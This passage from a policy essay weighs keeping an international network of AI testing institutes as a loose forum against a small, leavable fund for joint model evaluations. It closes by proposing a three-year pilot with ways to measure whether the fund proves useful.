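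There are good reasons to keep the Network as a forum. A government may be unwilling to join a body it can't leave. The United States stayed active in the Network after dropping out of its joint tests, but it might have left altogether if membership had required it to pay into a fund or test models with every partner. CGIAR's founders similarly attracted donors by letting each decide how much to give and to whom.

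Loose cooperation also allows institutes to develop different methods. If a hub had insisted on one set of instructions for the pilot's reading test, the institutes would not have seen how much better a skilled user could do than a casual one. Evaluation is a young field, and an early standard might spread a poor method to all ten members.

Wallsten cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people often manage shared resources successfully through several overlapping, partly independent organisations. But Wallsten adds that such organisations need common principles and concepts to coordinate their work. The Network's guidance provides some of these without creating a central authority.

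These arguments are strong against a treaty that members cannot leave or a central laboratory with a single set of methods, but weaker against a small fund that members can leave with a year's notice. Such a fund can also require a second tester to use its own methods when assessing how dangerous a model is. But a forum whose members can ignore requests cannot promise Kenya's central bank an answer in 12 weeks.

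Three or four willing members could try the fund for three years on two risks, while the rest of the Network continued as before. They could record how often results arrived before the decision, how often a second test changed a conclusion, and which officials used the findings. They could then spend less on replication if second tests rarely changed anything, and let the fund expire if no official had used the results.
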